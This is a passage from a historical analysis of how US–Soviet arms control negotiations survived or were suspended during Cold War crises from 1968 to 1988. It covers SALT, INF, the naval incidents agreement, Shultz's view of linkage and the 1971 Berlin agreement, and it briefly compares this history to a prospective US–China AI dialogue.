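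On 20 August 1968, Kosygin proposed that delegations meet in Geneva on 30 September. In a draft of the message, he suggested announcing the date on 22 August (Kosygin, 1968). Warsaw Pact troops entered Czechoslovakia on the night of the 20th. Soviet leaders apparently thought they could occupy an ally and announce arms talks in the same week. While Dobrynin was at the White House telling Johnson about the invasion, Secretary of State Dean Rusk was telling a Democratic Party committee to expect early missile talks, according to the CIA's *From Washington Post, Friday, 23 Aug 1968* (1968).

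Johnson postponed the announcement, and Washington told its diplomats in Moscow to keep their contacts to a minimum. But Johnson did not want to lose the talks, and in September he had his advisers sound out Dobrynin about beginning them at a summit. Moscow was willing, but some of Johnson's own officials had doubts. His national security adviser, Walt Rostow, thought the Kremlin should first set a date for withdrawing its troops. Charles Bohlen, a senior State Department expert on the Soviet Union, warned that a summit would look like forgiveness and would undercut efforts to strengthen NATO.

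Nixon's victory in November made a summit even harder to arrange. Defense Secretary Clark Clifford still favoured one, because he thought a Nixon team might need a year to get ready. The White House was considering 16 and 17 December. But Nixon had let Moscow know that he seriously objected, Soviet leaders gave no firm answer, and by 11 December Johnson's advisers were discouraged.

Clifford's estimate was close. SALT opened on 17 November 1969, 413 days after the date Kosygin had proposed.

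| Period | Days | Main reason for delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1968 – 20 January 1969 | 112 | The invasion, then the change of president |
| 20 January – 11 June 1969 | 142 | Nixon's review and his attempt at linkage |
| 11 June – 25 October 1969 | 136 | Moscow's slowness to accept a date |
| 25 October – 17 November 1969 | 23 | Ordinary preparation after the announcement |

The invasion directly explains at most the first 112 days of the delay, or about 27%, and the American election accounts for some of those. Soviet officials repeated their offer of talks on the day Nixon took office (Russian Life, 2007), so they were not holding up the talks by then.

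This arithmetic understates the harm in one respect. If delegations had met in Geneva on 30 September, Nixon would have inherited a negotiation, as Kennedy had in 1961. His review might well have taken longer than Kennedy's three months. But to use the talks as leverage on Moscow over Vietnam, he would have had to break them off, which is much harder to defend than declining to start them. The talks were easy to postpone because the invasion came when they had been proposed but had not begun. If a crisis broke out over Taiwan, an AI dialogue that had already met would likewise be harder to stop than one that had only been planned.

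The crisis also delayed a treaty that was already complete. The United States had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, on 1 July 1968, but the Senate did not approve it until March 1969.

Johnson is among those credited with calling the invasion "an accident on the road to détente". In *Was 1968 a Strategic Watershed of the Cold War?*, the historian Vojtech Mastny rejects the suggestion that it made no real difference. He uses archives from both alliances to argue that it was a turning point in how military strategy and détente affected each other. He may be right, but the delay to the missile talks is weak evidence for his case.

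### Wars in the Middle East and Africa, 1973–1978

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. On the night of 24 October, after Brezhnev hinted that he might send troops to Egypt on his own, Washington put its forces around the world on alert. This was probably the most dangerous moment between the superpowers since the Cuban missile crisis, but neither government suspended the SALT II talks. Nixon went to Moscow the next summer, and Ford met Brezhnev at Vladivostok in November 1974. The war did harden American opinion against détente, while Jackson was already gathering votes for his trade amendment.

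The civil war in Angola did more harm to arms control because it coincided with an American election campaign. In the winter of 1975–76 Cuban troops with Soviet weapons helped one faction win, and Congress refused to fund covert American aid to the other side. Kissinger still went to Moscow in January 1976 and made some progress on SALT II. But Ford was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, and the Pentagon disliked the terms under discussion. In March Ford announced that he would no longer use the word "détente", and he postponed the agreement until after the election, which he lost. Angola probably made compromise politically riskier for Ford, but he might have postponed the agreement anyway, because the remaining disputes, over cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber, were hard to settle.

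In July 1977 Somalia invaded the Ogaden, a mainly Somali region of Ethiopia. The Soviet Union had armed Somalia but now sided with Ethiopia, and that winter it flew in weapons and advisers while Cuba supplied combat troops. By March 1978 they had helped Ethiopia drive out the Somali army.

The disagreement between Vance and Brzezinski now became acute. According to TIME's *Nation*, Vance argued that it was hard to accuse Moscow of aggression because Ethiopia had asked for help against an invader. In early March, Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that Moscow wanted stable relations only where they suited Soviet interests and would push for advantage everywhere else. He wanted to suspend some joint programmes (beginning with space), move an aircraft carrier into the region, and cooperate more closely with China,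 the subject on which he thought Moscow was most sensitive.

He did not propose suspending SALT. He mainly predicted that the American right would use Ethiopia to argue that the administration was weak, making a reasonable agreement harder to reach. "Whether we like it or not, there is thus a linkage," he wrote. He also wanted to keep telling Moscow that it was creating the linkage itself, because Soviet officials plainly disliked hearing this. Carter wrote on the memorandum, "I'm concerned, but we mustn't overreact."

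Brzezinski had already made the argument to the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin. According to *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1978), Brzezinski warned on 1 March that the Horn of Africa could hurt relations in a congressional election year, as Angola had in 1976. Dobrynin replied that the administration itself was stirring up the alarm. When Brzezinski asked for some assurance, even unofficial, that the Cubans would leave, Dobrynin said that Cuba was a sovereign country and that he had no authority to discuss its position. He made no concession on the Soviet presence either.

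Carter sided with Vance, and the SALT II negotiators kept meeting. Ethiopian forces stopped at the Somali border, and Vance told Dobrynin on 16 March that he was pleased, according to the National Security Archive's *Global Competition and the Deterioration of U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1977-1980*. Cuban troops stayed in Ethiopia for years. American officials did suspend separate talks on limiting naval forces in the Indian Ocean, and these never resumed. In 1979 Carter boasted that disputes elsewhere had never interrupted SALT. That was fair, but Washington had been willing to give up talks it valued less.

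Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II 15 months after the Somali retreat from the Ogaden, so Brzezinski's later claim that "SALT lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden" is wrong about the negotiations. It is more plausible about American support for the treaty, though the Ogaden was one grievance among several. Louise Woodroofe's history *Buried in the Sands of the Ogaden* starts from the remark and treats the conflict as a critical turning point in détente. Brzezinski gave a different account in a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, saying he had hoped SALT would steady the nuclear competition and so make political conflicts easier to handle. That reasoning supported finishing the agreement before the conflicts had eased, as Vance had wanted.

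### The brigade in Cuba and the invasion of Afghanistan

In August 1979, while the Senate was holding hearings on SALT II, American intelligence concluded that a Soviet combat brigade of two to three thousand troops was in Cuba. Senator Frank Church, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, made this public on 30 August. Church supported arms control but faced a hard fight for re-election in Idaho, and he soon said that the Senate was unlikely to approve the treaty while the brigade remained. The Soviet government replied that the troops had been there since 1962 to train Cubans. It was largely right about the date, which embarrassed the Carter administration, which had just called the brigade's presence unacceptable.

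Carter could not get the troops out. On 1 October he announced closer surveillance of Cuba and a new military headquarters for the Caribbean, said that the brigade was no reason to return to the Cold War, and urged the Senate to carry on with the treaty. Church's committee had lost several weeks, and endorsed the treaty in November by nine votes to six, or 60%. Carter needed two-thirds of the full Senate, which was probably harder to persuade.

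Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the Senate debate on the treaty. In *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary*, Carter (1980) still called ratification a national interest, but said the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time" to consider the treaty. He set no condition Moscow could meet to revive it, and said only that the delay would last while he and Congress assessed Soviet intentions and dealt with the crisis.

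Ratification of SALT II was already in doubt before the invasion. Nineteen senators had written to Carter about their concerns, and he replied on 17 December in his *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979). Three days later the Armed Services Committee adopted a report against the treaty by ten votes to none, with seven members declining to take a side. Byrd had come to support the treaty by then, but many letters and petitions against it were arriving from West Virginia. The Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* says that the invasion "further eroded" the treaty's chances.

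Politics also influenced the request. According to a press report in the CIA's files, Democratic leaders in the Senate urged Carter to make the request, and one said they wanted to stop Republicans from claiming to have forced him to withdraw the treaty. The Republican leader, Howard Baker, was running for president at the time. Politicians had also been thinking about who would take the blame in Geneva in 1959.

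SALT II might still have passed without the invasion of Afghanistan, since the vote could have gone either way in December. *Delay on SALT* (Southerland, 1980) reports that the administration had planned to begin the debate early in 1980 and hold a vote in early spring. The 19 senators had commended what Carter and his defense secretary said about their five-year military budget, so more spending might have won some of them over, much as Kennedy's promises about underground testing had helped in 1963. After the invasion, Carter would almost certainly have lost, and a formal defeat would have been harder to undo than a postponement. Arms control specialists whom Southerland interviewed doubted that the Senate would approve the treaty in 1980, "if at all".

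Carter did not extend his response to other negotiations. In early 1980 he told the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that he had not withdrawn the treaty and still hoped to ask the Senate to act on it. He also thought it important to continue the Vienna talks on reducing conventional forces in Europe, according to a letter published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. The Office of the Historian records that his officials kept debating whether, how and when to revive SALT II, but he left office without doing so.

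### How long each stoppage lasted

| Crisis or event | What stopped | Who stopped it | How long | What restarted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin ultimatum, November 1958 | Nothing | – | – | – |
| U-2 incident, May 1960 | The leaders' summit; the Geneva talks continued | Khrushchev | 13 months | Kennedy's arrival in office |
| Change of president, December 1960 | Test-ban conference | The three governments | 3 months | A new American team |
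| Berlin crisis, summer 1961 | The pause in testing; talks continued | Moscow | 23 months, to the signing of the partial ban | Agreement to leave out underground tests |
| Deadlock over inspection, January 1962 | Test-ban conference | Moscow, by TIME's account | Under 2 months | A new committee |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Nothing for long | – | – | – |
| Czechoslovakia, August 1968 | Missile talks due in September | Washington | 413 days, 112 of them before Nixon took office | Nixon's offer and Moscow's acceptance |
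| October War, 1973 | Nothing | – | – | – |
| Angola, 1975–76 | Efforts to finish SALT II | Ford | About a year | Carter's election |
| Ogaden, 1977–78 | Indian Ocean talks; SALT II continued | Washington | Permanently | Nothing |
| Soviet brigade in Cuba, 1979 | Senate committee's work on SALT II | Senators | Several weeks | Carter's decision to accept the brigade |
| Afghanistan, December 1979 | Senate action on SALT II | Carter | Permanently | Nothing |

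Once major negotiations had begun, they usually survived a crisis. Keeping delegates in Geneva took little effort, a president could do it without asking Congress, and whoever sent them home risked being blamed. Talks that had not yet opened were easier to postpone, and the Indian Ocean talks show that a government might give up a negotiation it did not value highly. Even the survival of talks is only partly reassuring, because the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 show that negotiators can keep meeting while the restraint they are trying to make permanent disappears.

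American elections also explain more of the interruptions in the table than a list of foreign crises would suggest. The long delays of 1968–69 and 1976, and the abandonment of SALT II, all fell in or just after a presidential election year. Opponents of arms control could campaign on Soviet conduct, and each time the new administration wanted to start with its own policy.

Arms treaties were most vulnerable to crises while they waited for Senate approval. The test-ban treaty was approved 50 days after it was signed, and the ABM Treaty after 69. SALT II had been waiting for 199 days when Carter asked for the delay, and in that time both the dispute over the Soviet brigade in Cuba and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had occurred. The long wait was partly a result of the treaty's weak support, since one with a safe majority would probably have come to a vote sooner.

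## How arms control was kept apart from the wider quarrel, 1980–1988

Washington and Moscow kept to most of SALT II's limits for almost seven years, although the Senate never voted on the treaty. Soviet troops fought in Afghanistan the whole time, and Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, was president for most of that time. Officials also kept several smaller channels open, and diplomats negotiated over missiles in Europe through two serious crises.

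### Observing a treaty without ratifying it

SALT II limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers each, a ceiling that would fall to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, no more than 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Carter said the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

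Reagan took much the same position in 1982, just before new talks on cutting long-range weapons (START). He decided not to "undercut" SALT II, or the SALT I freeze that had already expired, as long as Moscow showed equal restraint, as he recalled in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986). In a text held by the Reagan Library, he said that this would not harm American security if Congress paid for new weapons, and that mutual restraint would help stability while the two sides negotiated deeper cuts.

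To stay within the SALT II limits, the United States had to scrap old weapons as it deployed new ones. As the Air Force fitted cruise missiles to its B-52 bombers, the Navy dismantled ageing Poseidon submarines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. In September 1985 the Navy took another Poseidon submarine out of service because a new Trident submarine would have pushed the country over the limit on missiles with multiple warheads.

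The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* complained that Moscow was not doing the same, and put the Soviet force at least 250 above the ceiling of 2,250. But the Soviet Union had declared 2,504 missiles and bombers when Brezhnev signed the treaty, and it would have had to scrap the surplus only once the treaty took effect. Most of the alleged excess therefore already existed at the signing. A promise not to undercut a treaty tends to lead to such disputes because it doesn't specify which obligations apply or when they begin.

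Some American complaints were stronger. SALT II allowed each side one new type of long-range land-based missile, and Washington said the Soviet SS-25 was a second. Moscow called it an improved version of an older missile. Soviet engineers also encrypted almost all the signals their missiles sent back during test flights, which made it harder for Americans to check several of the treaty's limits. The strongest complaint was about a large radar far inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. Moscow said the radar was for tracking satellites, but admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

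The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which Reagan issued in February 1987, assessed the strength of the evidence for these charges. Of its six findings on the ABM Treaty, only the one on Krasnoyarsk alleged an outright violation. The others were qualified with terms such as "ambiguous" and "probably".

In June 1985 Reagan gave Moscow more time to correct its behaviour, and on 27 May 1986 he announced that SALT would no longer govern American decisions. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 in any case. He kept within its limits until 28 November 1986, when the Air Force finished converting its 131st B-52. That bomber put the United States one over the treaty's limit of 1,320, which covered both converted bombers and the country's 1,190 multiple-warhead missiles.

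*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* advised Reagan to act before NATO ministers met in December, and to let the Pentagon announce the change so that it would not look like a new decision. In the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*, the Republican senator John Chafee said the administration had given Moscow an excuse to resume an arms race that it could win in the short run. Fifteen senators from both parties had urged Reagan to stay within the SALT limits.

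The end of SALT II observance was a contained failure. Reagan had told Moscow in June 1985 that he would judge it on four things, which did not include Afghanistan or Poland: restraint comparable to his own, compliance, its military build-up, and its seriousness in arms negotiations. After announcing the end of observance, he sent a delegation to a special meeting in July 1986 at Moscow's request. There, the Americans promised not to deploy more long-range missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union had, as long as the threat did not change significantly. Moscow rejected a proposal for new mutual restraint, but arms talks continued.

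### Channels that stayed open

The July 1986 meeting took place in the Standing Consultative Commission, one of three permanent channels the two governments had set up before or during détente.

| Channel | Who took part | How often | What protected it from politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | A commissioner on each side, with a deputy and technical advisers | At least twice a year, in Geneva | Secrecy, and a mandate written into the ABM Treaty |
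| Hotline | Operators and translators, who passed on messages between leaders | Staffed day and night | No meetings to cancel |
| Incidents at Sea reviews | Delegations of naval officers, led by admirals | Once a year, in Washington and Moscow by turns | Narrow subject matter, and both navies' wish to keep it |

The commission handled compliance questions and worked out procedures for tasks such as dismantling old launchers. Robert Buchheim and Sidney Graybeal, who had both led the American side, described its work in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The president appointed the American commissioner, and Buchheim held the rank of ambassador. The two sides had completed 15 sessions by the summer of 1979. They usually told the press only when a session opened and closed and where they would meet, and neither commissioner could publish the proceedings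 without the other's consent.

Graybeal thought this privacy helped because the delegates could clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders declared it a violation. He also told the senators that the rule could not stop either government from publishing. The Americans had raised eight questions about Soviet compliance with SALT I, including whether Soviet crews had tested an air-defence radar as part of a missile defence. That activity stopped soon after the Americans raised it. Moscow had complaints too, and Graybeal accepted that the one about American shelters over missile silos was legitimate.

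The commission kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan, but it became less useful. Between January 1984 and December 1985, Congress received four reports accusing Moscow of violations, three from the administration and one from an independent committee. Private discussion in Geneva could achieve little once the accusations were public and the Soviets had hardened their position. The commission never settled the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Secrecy had helped it keep working despite news of Soviet conduct in other countries, but that was not enough once the president and Congress lost patience with its results.

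The hotline was simpler to keep apart from the wider quarrel. Since 1963 it had carried written messages between the Pentagon and Moscow, and operators tested it every hour. Carter used it in the last days of 1979 to protest to Brezhnev about Afghanistan. In 1983 American and Soviet technicians began discussing how to add fax machines, which would let leaders send maps and diagrams. The two sides agreed on the upgrade in July 1984, when they had no nuclear arms talks under way.

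The two navies came closer to losing their channel of communication. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required ships to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions, and it barred simulated attacks. It also let the navies protest through their attachés in the two capitals without waiting for the annual review. In *Trust Began with a Lie*, Winkler (2016) recounts that Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, preparing the first American delegation in 1973, told his officers not to posture, brag or look for secrets. His Soviet counterpart was the first deputy chief of the naval staff, so both sides had sent men with real authority over ships.

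In April 1980 the US Navy sent the *Harlan County* to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement six times in eight days. Two more incidents followed. The next annual review was due in Moscow on 12 May, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing it. Pentagon officials were already wondering whether to delay it or move it to Vienna because of Afghanistan. Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked them out of it. Cifrino warned that Moscow could call a postponement a breach and insist on renegotiating the agreement. The annual review was also the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County* incidents.

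The Americans went to Moscow for the naval talks, but cut the visit from ten days to five and declined to travel outside the capital. Their hosts were rather hurt and repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The 1981 meeting in Washington was also shortened. Soviet officers had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they visited the Smithsonian and a home-and-garden store in the Virginia suburbs. Papers in the Reagan Library's *Navy* file show that the State Department, the Pentagon and White House staff all wanted to keep the talks. Dennis Blair, who had attended one of the sessions, thought the Soviets saw them as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club" and valued them even more than the Americans did.

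This arrangement let Washington show its displeasure without giving up the meeting, and it led both sides to change their behavior. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested under the agreement, and their Pacific Fleet commander recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out, and they did". The Soviets were conciliatory at the 1984 review. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers raised concerns.

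Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger took the snubs too far in 1985, after a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed an American liaison officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, on 24 March. In protest, Weinberger ordered that year's naval review to go ahead without any social events, and the Soviets pulled out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, he overrode the Navy and did not consult Secretary of State George Shultz or the national security adviser. The earlier, shorter meetings had still included a dinner and a reception. If Blair was right about what the Soviet navy wanted from the talks, cancelling these events made the talks much less valuable to it.

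The two navies probably made up the missed meeting, because they called the 2012 review their 40th, and annual meetings from 1973 would make exactly 40. Shultz had responded to Nicholson's death by agreeing with Dobrynin that army commanders in Europe should also meet, to prevent similar incidents (Papers Past, *Shooting leads to talks*). Senior officers met on 12 April, less than three weeks after the killing (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1985).

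The naval agreement worked less well where Moscow thought its territory was at stake. In February 1988 two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, sailed into waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), Soviet ships radioed that they had authority to strike the American ships and then deliberately bumped both. The agreement's rules about safe distances could not prevent the collisions because the Soviet side had ordered them. The Senate still approved the INF treaty three months later.

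Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, examined whether the naval agreement could be a model for the United States and China. They traced the agreement to three conditions: both governments feared that an incident at sea could escalate, both navies increasingly carried out similar surveillance, and détente had improved relations. The agreement outlived détente, so the first two conditions were probably enough to sustain it. Redden and Saunders found all three too weak to restrain Chinese forces off China's coast, where Beijing objected to American surveillance altogether.

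### Missile talks through two crises

In December 1979, two weeks before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, NATO decided to put 572 new American missiles in Western Europe starting in 1983. The missiles were meant to counter the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach any Western European capital. NATO also offered to negotiate limits on such missiles in the meantime. Many West European voters opposed the deployment, and their governments could hardly defend it without the offer of talks. Washington therefore needed the talks in order to deploy its missiles.

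Moscow first refused to talk unless NATO suspended its decision to deploy new missiles in Europe. Brezhnev dropped that condition when the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, visited him in the summer of 1980, and preliminary talks opened in Geneva on 17 October. They lasted a month and produced no agreement. Carter had responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by shelving SALT II, embargoing grain and boycotting the Moscow Olympics, but he still agreed to new arms talks within ten months of the invasion.

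Reagan's negotiator, Paul Nitze, began formal INF talks with Yuli Kvitsinsky on 30 November 1981. Two weeks later the Polish government imposed martial law, and Reagan blamed Moscow. He barred the Soviet airline from landing in the United States, and his administration did not offer talks on restoring flights until August 1985 (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1985). The INF negotiators kept meeting, but Reagan put off setting a date for START, which did not open until June 1982. As in 1968, talks that had not yet begun were easier to delay.

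In July 1982, during a walk in the mountains near Geneva, Nitze and Kvitsinsky sketched a compromise that would have limited each side to 75 launchers in Europe and kept out the Pershing II, the fast American missile that most worried Soviet leaders. Both governments rejected it. Weinberger's Pentagon did not want to give up the Pershing, and Soviet leaders still hoped that protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment without Soviet concessions. These reasons mattered more than the disputes over Poland and Afghanistan.

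Soviet forces shot down KAL 007 on 1 September 1983, killing 269 people, including a member of Congress. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the diplomatic record for these years, Shultz kept his appointment with Gromyko in Madrid a few days later and used it to rebuke him for the attack and for Moscow's refusal to admit fault. Reagan suspended several lesser negotiations, including one on cultural exchanges, but sent Nitze back to the arms talks in Geneva on schedule. With American missiles due in Europe that autumn, he had a strong interest in showing allied voters that he was still negotiating.

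### The walkout and the return

On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament voted to accept the missiles, and the first of them began to arrive. The Soviet delegation left the INF talks the next day. In December Moscow also declined to set a date for resuming START or the Vienna talks on conventional forces in Europe, though it returned to Vienna in March 1984.

Soviet leaders said they would return to the INF talks only if NATO removed the missiles. This attempt to use the talks as leverage failed because NATO governments had gone through years of protests to deploy the missiles and would not remove them to save a negotiation. By staying away, Moscow gave up its best forum for limiting the missiles while more of them arrived in Europe.

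Moscow also had a reason to return in the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme Reagan had announced in March 1983 to develop defences against missiles, partly in space. Soviet leaders feared that it would upset the strategic balance, and they needed talks to negotiate limits on it. In January 1985 Shultz and Gromyko agreed on new three-part talks on long-range weapons, INF, and defence and space. These opened in Geneva on 12 March, 475 days after the walkout, with the American missiles still in Europe. Although no outside crisis had caused this interruption, it was longer than the 413-day delay after the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

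After returning to the talks, Moscow still used linkage, but now it tied the three subjects to one another. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on enormous cuts, but Gorbachev insisted on a single package that would have confined SDI research to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. In National Security Decision Directive 260, Reagan called this packaging a "major step backward". On 28 February 1987, less than two weeks after Reagan's staff distributed the directive, Gorbachev offered to sign a separate INF agreement.

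The two leaders signed the treaty on 8 December. It required their countries to destroy 2,692 missiles within three years, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, and to let inspectors watch. Separating two arms control issues, INF and SDI, had made the agreement possible. While they were linked, Reagan's refusal to limit his defence programme had blocked a treaty that both governments otherwise wanted.

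### Shultz and the limits of linkage

Reagan at first opposed keeping arms control separate from other disputes. At his first news conference as president, on 29 January 1981, he said arms negotiators had to take account of everything else Moscow was doing, and added, "I believe in linkage." But in April he lifted Carter's embargo on grain sales, as he had promised American farmers, although Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. The INF talks opened that November, also without a Soviet concession on Afghanistan.

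In January 1983, Reagan signed a directive that set out a fuller policy toward Moscow. According to the Office of the Historian, it established a four-part agenda of arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and bilateral relations. American officials would raise all four with their Soviet counterparts, which satisfied Nixon's old concern that Moscow should see the connections between issues. But an agreement on one did not have to wait for progress on the others.

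Shultz then had to fight for access to Reagan to carry out the agenda, and by June 1983 he had won weekly meetings. Weinberger continued to argue that negotiating with the Soviets was futile, while Jack Matlock, who became the White House's main adviser on the Soviet Union, sided with Shultz. Shultz and Matlock were winning the debate even in the autumn of 1983, when Soviet conduct gave their opponents plenty of arguments against negotiating.

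In a speech on 18 October 1984, published as Shultz (1984), *Managing the U.S.-Soviet relationship over the long term*, the secretary of state asked whether Washington should refuse agreements in one area because Moscow had done something outrageous in another. He thought it sometimes should, because a government too eager for good relations might overlook behaviour that made them impossible. But he argued that if Washington applied linkage rigidly, Moscow would control the pace of the relationship, because any Soviet outrage would oblige the United States to stop work it had begun for its own benefit.

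This is a good argument against automatic suspension, though it leaves the hard decisions to judgement. Shultz did not promise to continue arms talks whatever Moscow did, and Soviet leaders could not be sure how he would respond to a worse crisis than KAL 007. His policy was also easier to defend in 1984 than in 1981, since the United States had rearmed and it was Moscow that had walked out of the talks.

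The Office of the Historian records that the administration kept the four-part agenda after Gorbachev came to power. Shultz was careful not to present arms agreements as proof that the broader quarrel was over. In February 1988, two months after the INF treaty, he said that recent agreements did not yet amount to a qualitative change in relations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Says U.S., Soviets May Be Nearing Better Ties*.

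### Did insulation reward aggression?

Critics of keeping arms control separate could point to the Soviet war in Afghanistan. By the time Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF treaty, the war had lasted nearly eight years and killed at least hundreds of thousands of Afghans. In that time Moscow had obtained new arms talks, three summits and a treaty that removed the American missiles it feared most. A Soviet leader might reasonably have concluded that Washington's anger would pass, and that an invasion need not stop him from getting what he wanted in the Geneva arms talks. Senator Gordon Humphrey, one of the Afghan resistance's strongest supporters in Congress, was among only five senators who voted against the treaty in May 1988.

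Reagan's defenders replied that he was punishing Moscow in Afghanistan itself. The CIA was arming the resistance through Pakistan and stepped up the effort as the arms talks advanced. On 27 March 1985, two weeks after negotiators returned to Geneva, Reagan signed a directive that raised the programme's goal to driving Soviet forces out. Afghan fighters first shot down Soviet helicopters with American Stinger missiles in September 1986, about two weeks before the Reykjavik summit. By common estimates, American funding rose from tens of millions of dollars a year in the early 1980s to about $630 million in 1987, and Saudi Arabia roughly matched it.

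Reagan also pursued a diplomatic settlement in Afghanistan separately from arms control. In a speech to the United Nations in October 1985, he proposed a process for ending five wars, including the one there, according to a summary in the Reagan Library. United Nations mediators were already running talks between Pakistan and the Afghan government, and these led to the April 1988 agreement under which Soviet troops withdrew.

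The reply is persuasive but limited. Soviet leaders decided in November 1986 to withdraw from Afghanistan within about two years, more than a year before they had an INF treaty. The war was expensive and going badly, and Gorbachev wanted to concentrate on reform at home. Historians disagree about how much the Stingers contributed. But withholding the treaty in 1987 would have meant demanding a withdrawal Moscow had already decided on and leaving some 1,800 Soviet missiles in place. The treaty was also a poor reward for aggression, since Moscow had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Washington.

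The reply is a weaker defence of the policy before 1986. For years, American aid made the occupation harder for the Soviets without ending it, and Afghans did nearly all the fighting and dying. The reply would not have satisfied someone who thought Washington owed the Afghans every available form of pressure. But the history of 1969 gives little reason to think that suspending arms talks would have helped them.

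To negotiate with Moscow while supplying the Afghan resistance, Washington also needed the war to stay outside the Soviet Union. Mohammad Yousaf, the Pakistani officer who ran the supply operation, wrote that in the spring of 1987 his government ordered a halt to raids across the Soviet border after Moscow threatened serious consequences. Washington could arm the Afghans without challenging any Soviet claim to territory, but it cannot do the same with Taiwan because Beijing regards arming the island as interference inside China.

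## Agreements that left a sovereignty dispute unsettled

American and Soviet diplomats could discuss missiles for weeks without mentioning Afghanistan. The disputes over Berlin and Taiwan were harder to leave out, because officials act on a view about who governs a place whenever they stamp a passport, collect a road toll or open an embassy there. Negotiators therefore settled these practical matters in words that let each side keep its claim. This method differs from linkage because neither side has to give way on sovereignty to get an agreement. It also goes further than insulation, because the two sides do negotiate about the disputed place.

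### Berlin, 1971

In 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each took a sector of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. West Berlin's two million people came to depend on West Germany, but land travel between the two crossed East Germany, whose guards could delay travellers. The Western powers maintained that all four governments still shared authority over the whole city, while the Soviet Union maintained that East Berlin was now East Germany's capital and that only West Berlin still had a special status. Neither side persuaded the other during the crises of 1958–1961 or in the years that followed.

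The American, British, French and Soviet ambassadors signed the Quadripartite Agreement on 3 September 1971. Its general provisions, printed in the United Nations' *Quadripartite Agreement* (1973), refer only to "the relevant area", where the four governments promised not to use force or change the situation unilaterally, "irrespective of the differences in legal views". According to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Four-Power Agreement on Berlin*, the Western powers took the area to be all of Berlin, while Moscow took it to be West Berlin alone. They could leave this unresolved because the promises covered West Berlin, where the trouble was, on either reading.

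The ambassadors were much more exact about practical matters, and in those provisions they named the western sectors. Moscow declared that civilian traffic to and from West Germany would be unimpeded. East German guards would check only the seals and papers of sealed lorries. They would not search travellers passing through, or their cars, unless they had good reason to suspect misuse of the route, and drivers would pay no individual tolls. The Western powers declared that West Berlin's ties with West Germany would be "maintained and developed", but that the western sectors were still not a "constituent part" of West Germany. A West Berliner who wanted a Soviet visa would show a passport stamped with a reference to the agreement, so that Soviet officials could accept the passport without accepting West Germany's view of West Berlin's status.

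Each side made its promises in a separate declaration about matters it already controlled, so neither had to endorse the other's reasons. Moscow wrote that it had obtained East Germany's agreement to the transit rules, which fitted its view that the roads belonged to a sovereign East German state. The Western powers wrote only that they had consulted West Germany, which fitted their view that authority in West Berlin was their own. Moscow promised only to "raise no objection" to West German diplomats representing West Berliners abroad.

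The authentic texts were in English, French and Russian, but not in German, the language of the officials who would have to apply the agreement. The two German governments were still arguing over translations on the morning of the signing. The State Department's *Berlin Talks* (1971) reports that the East Germans accepted *Bindungen*, a strong word for "ties", at 10.30 and a compromise on "constituent part" at 11.00. The ambassadors signed at 13.03. The agreement on *Bindungen* did not last, as the Deutschlandmuseum notes that East Germany's version used only the word "connections".

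### What West Germany contributed

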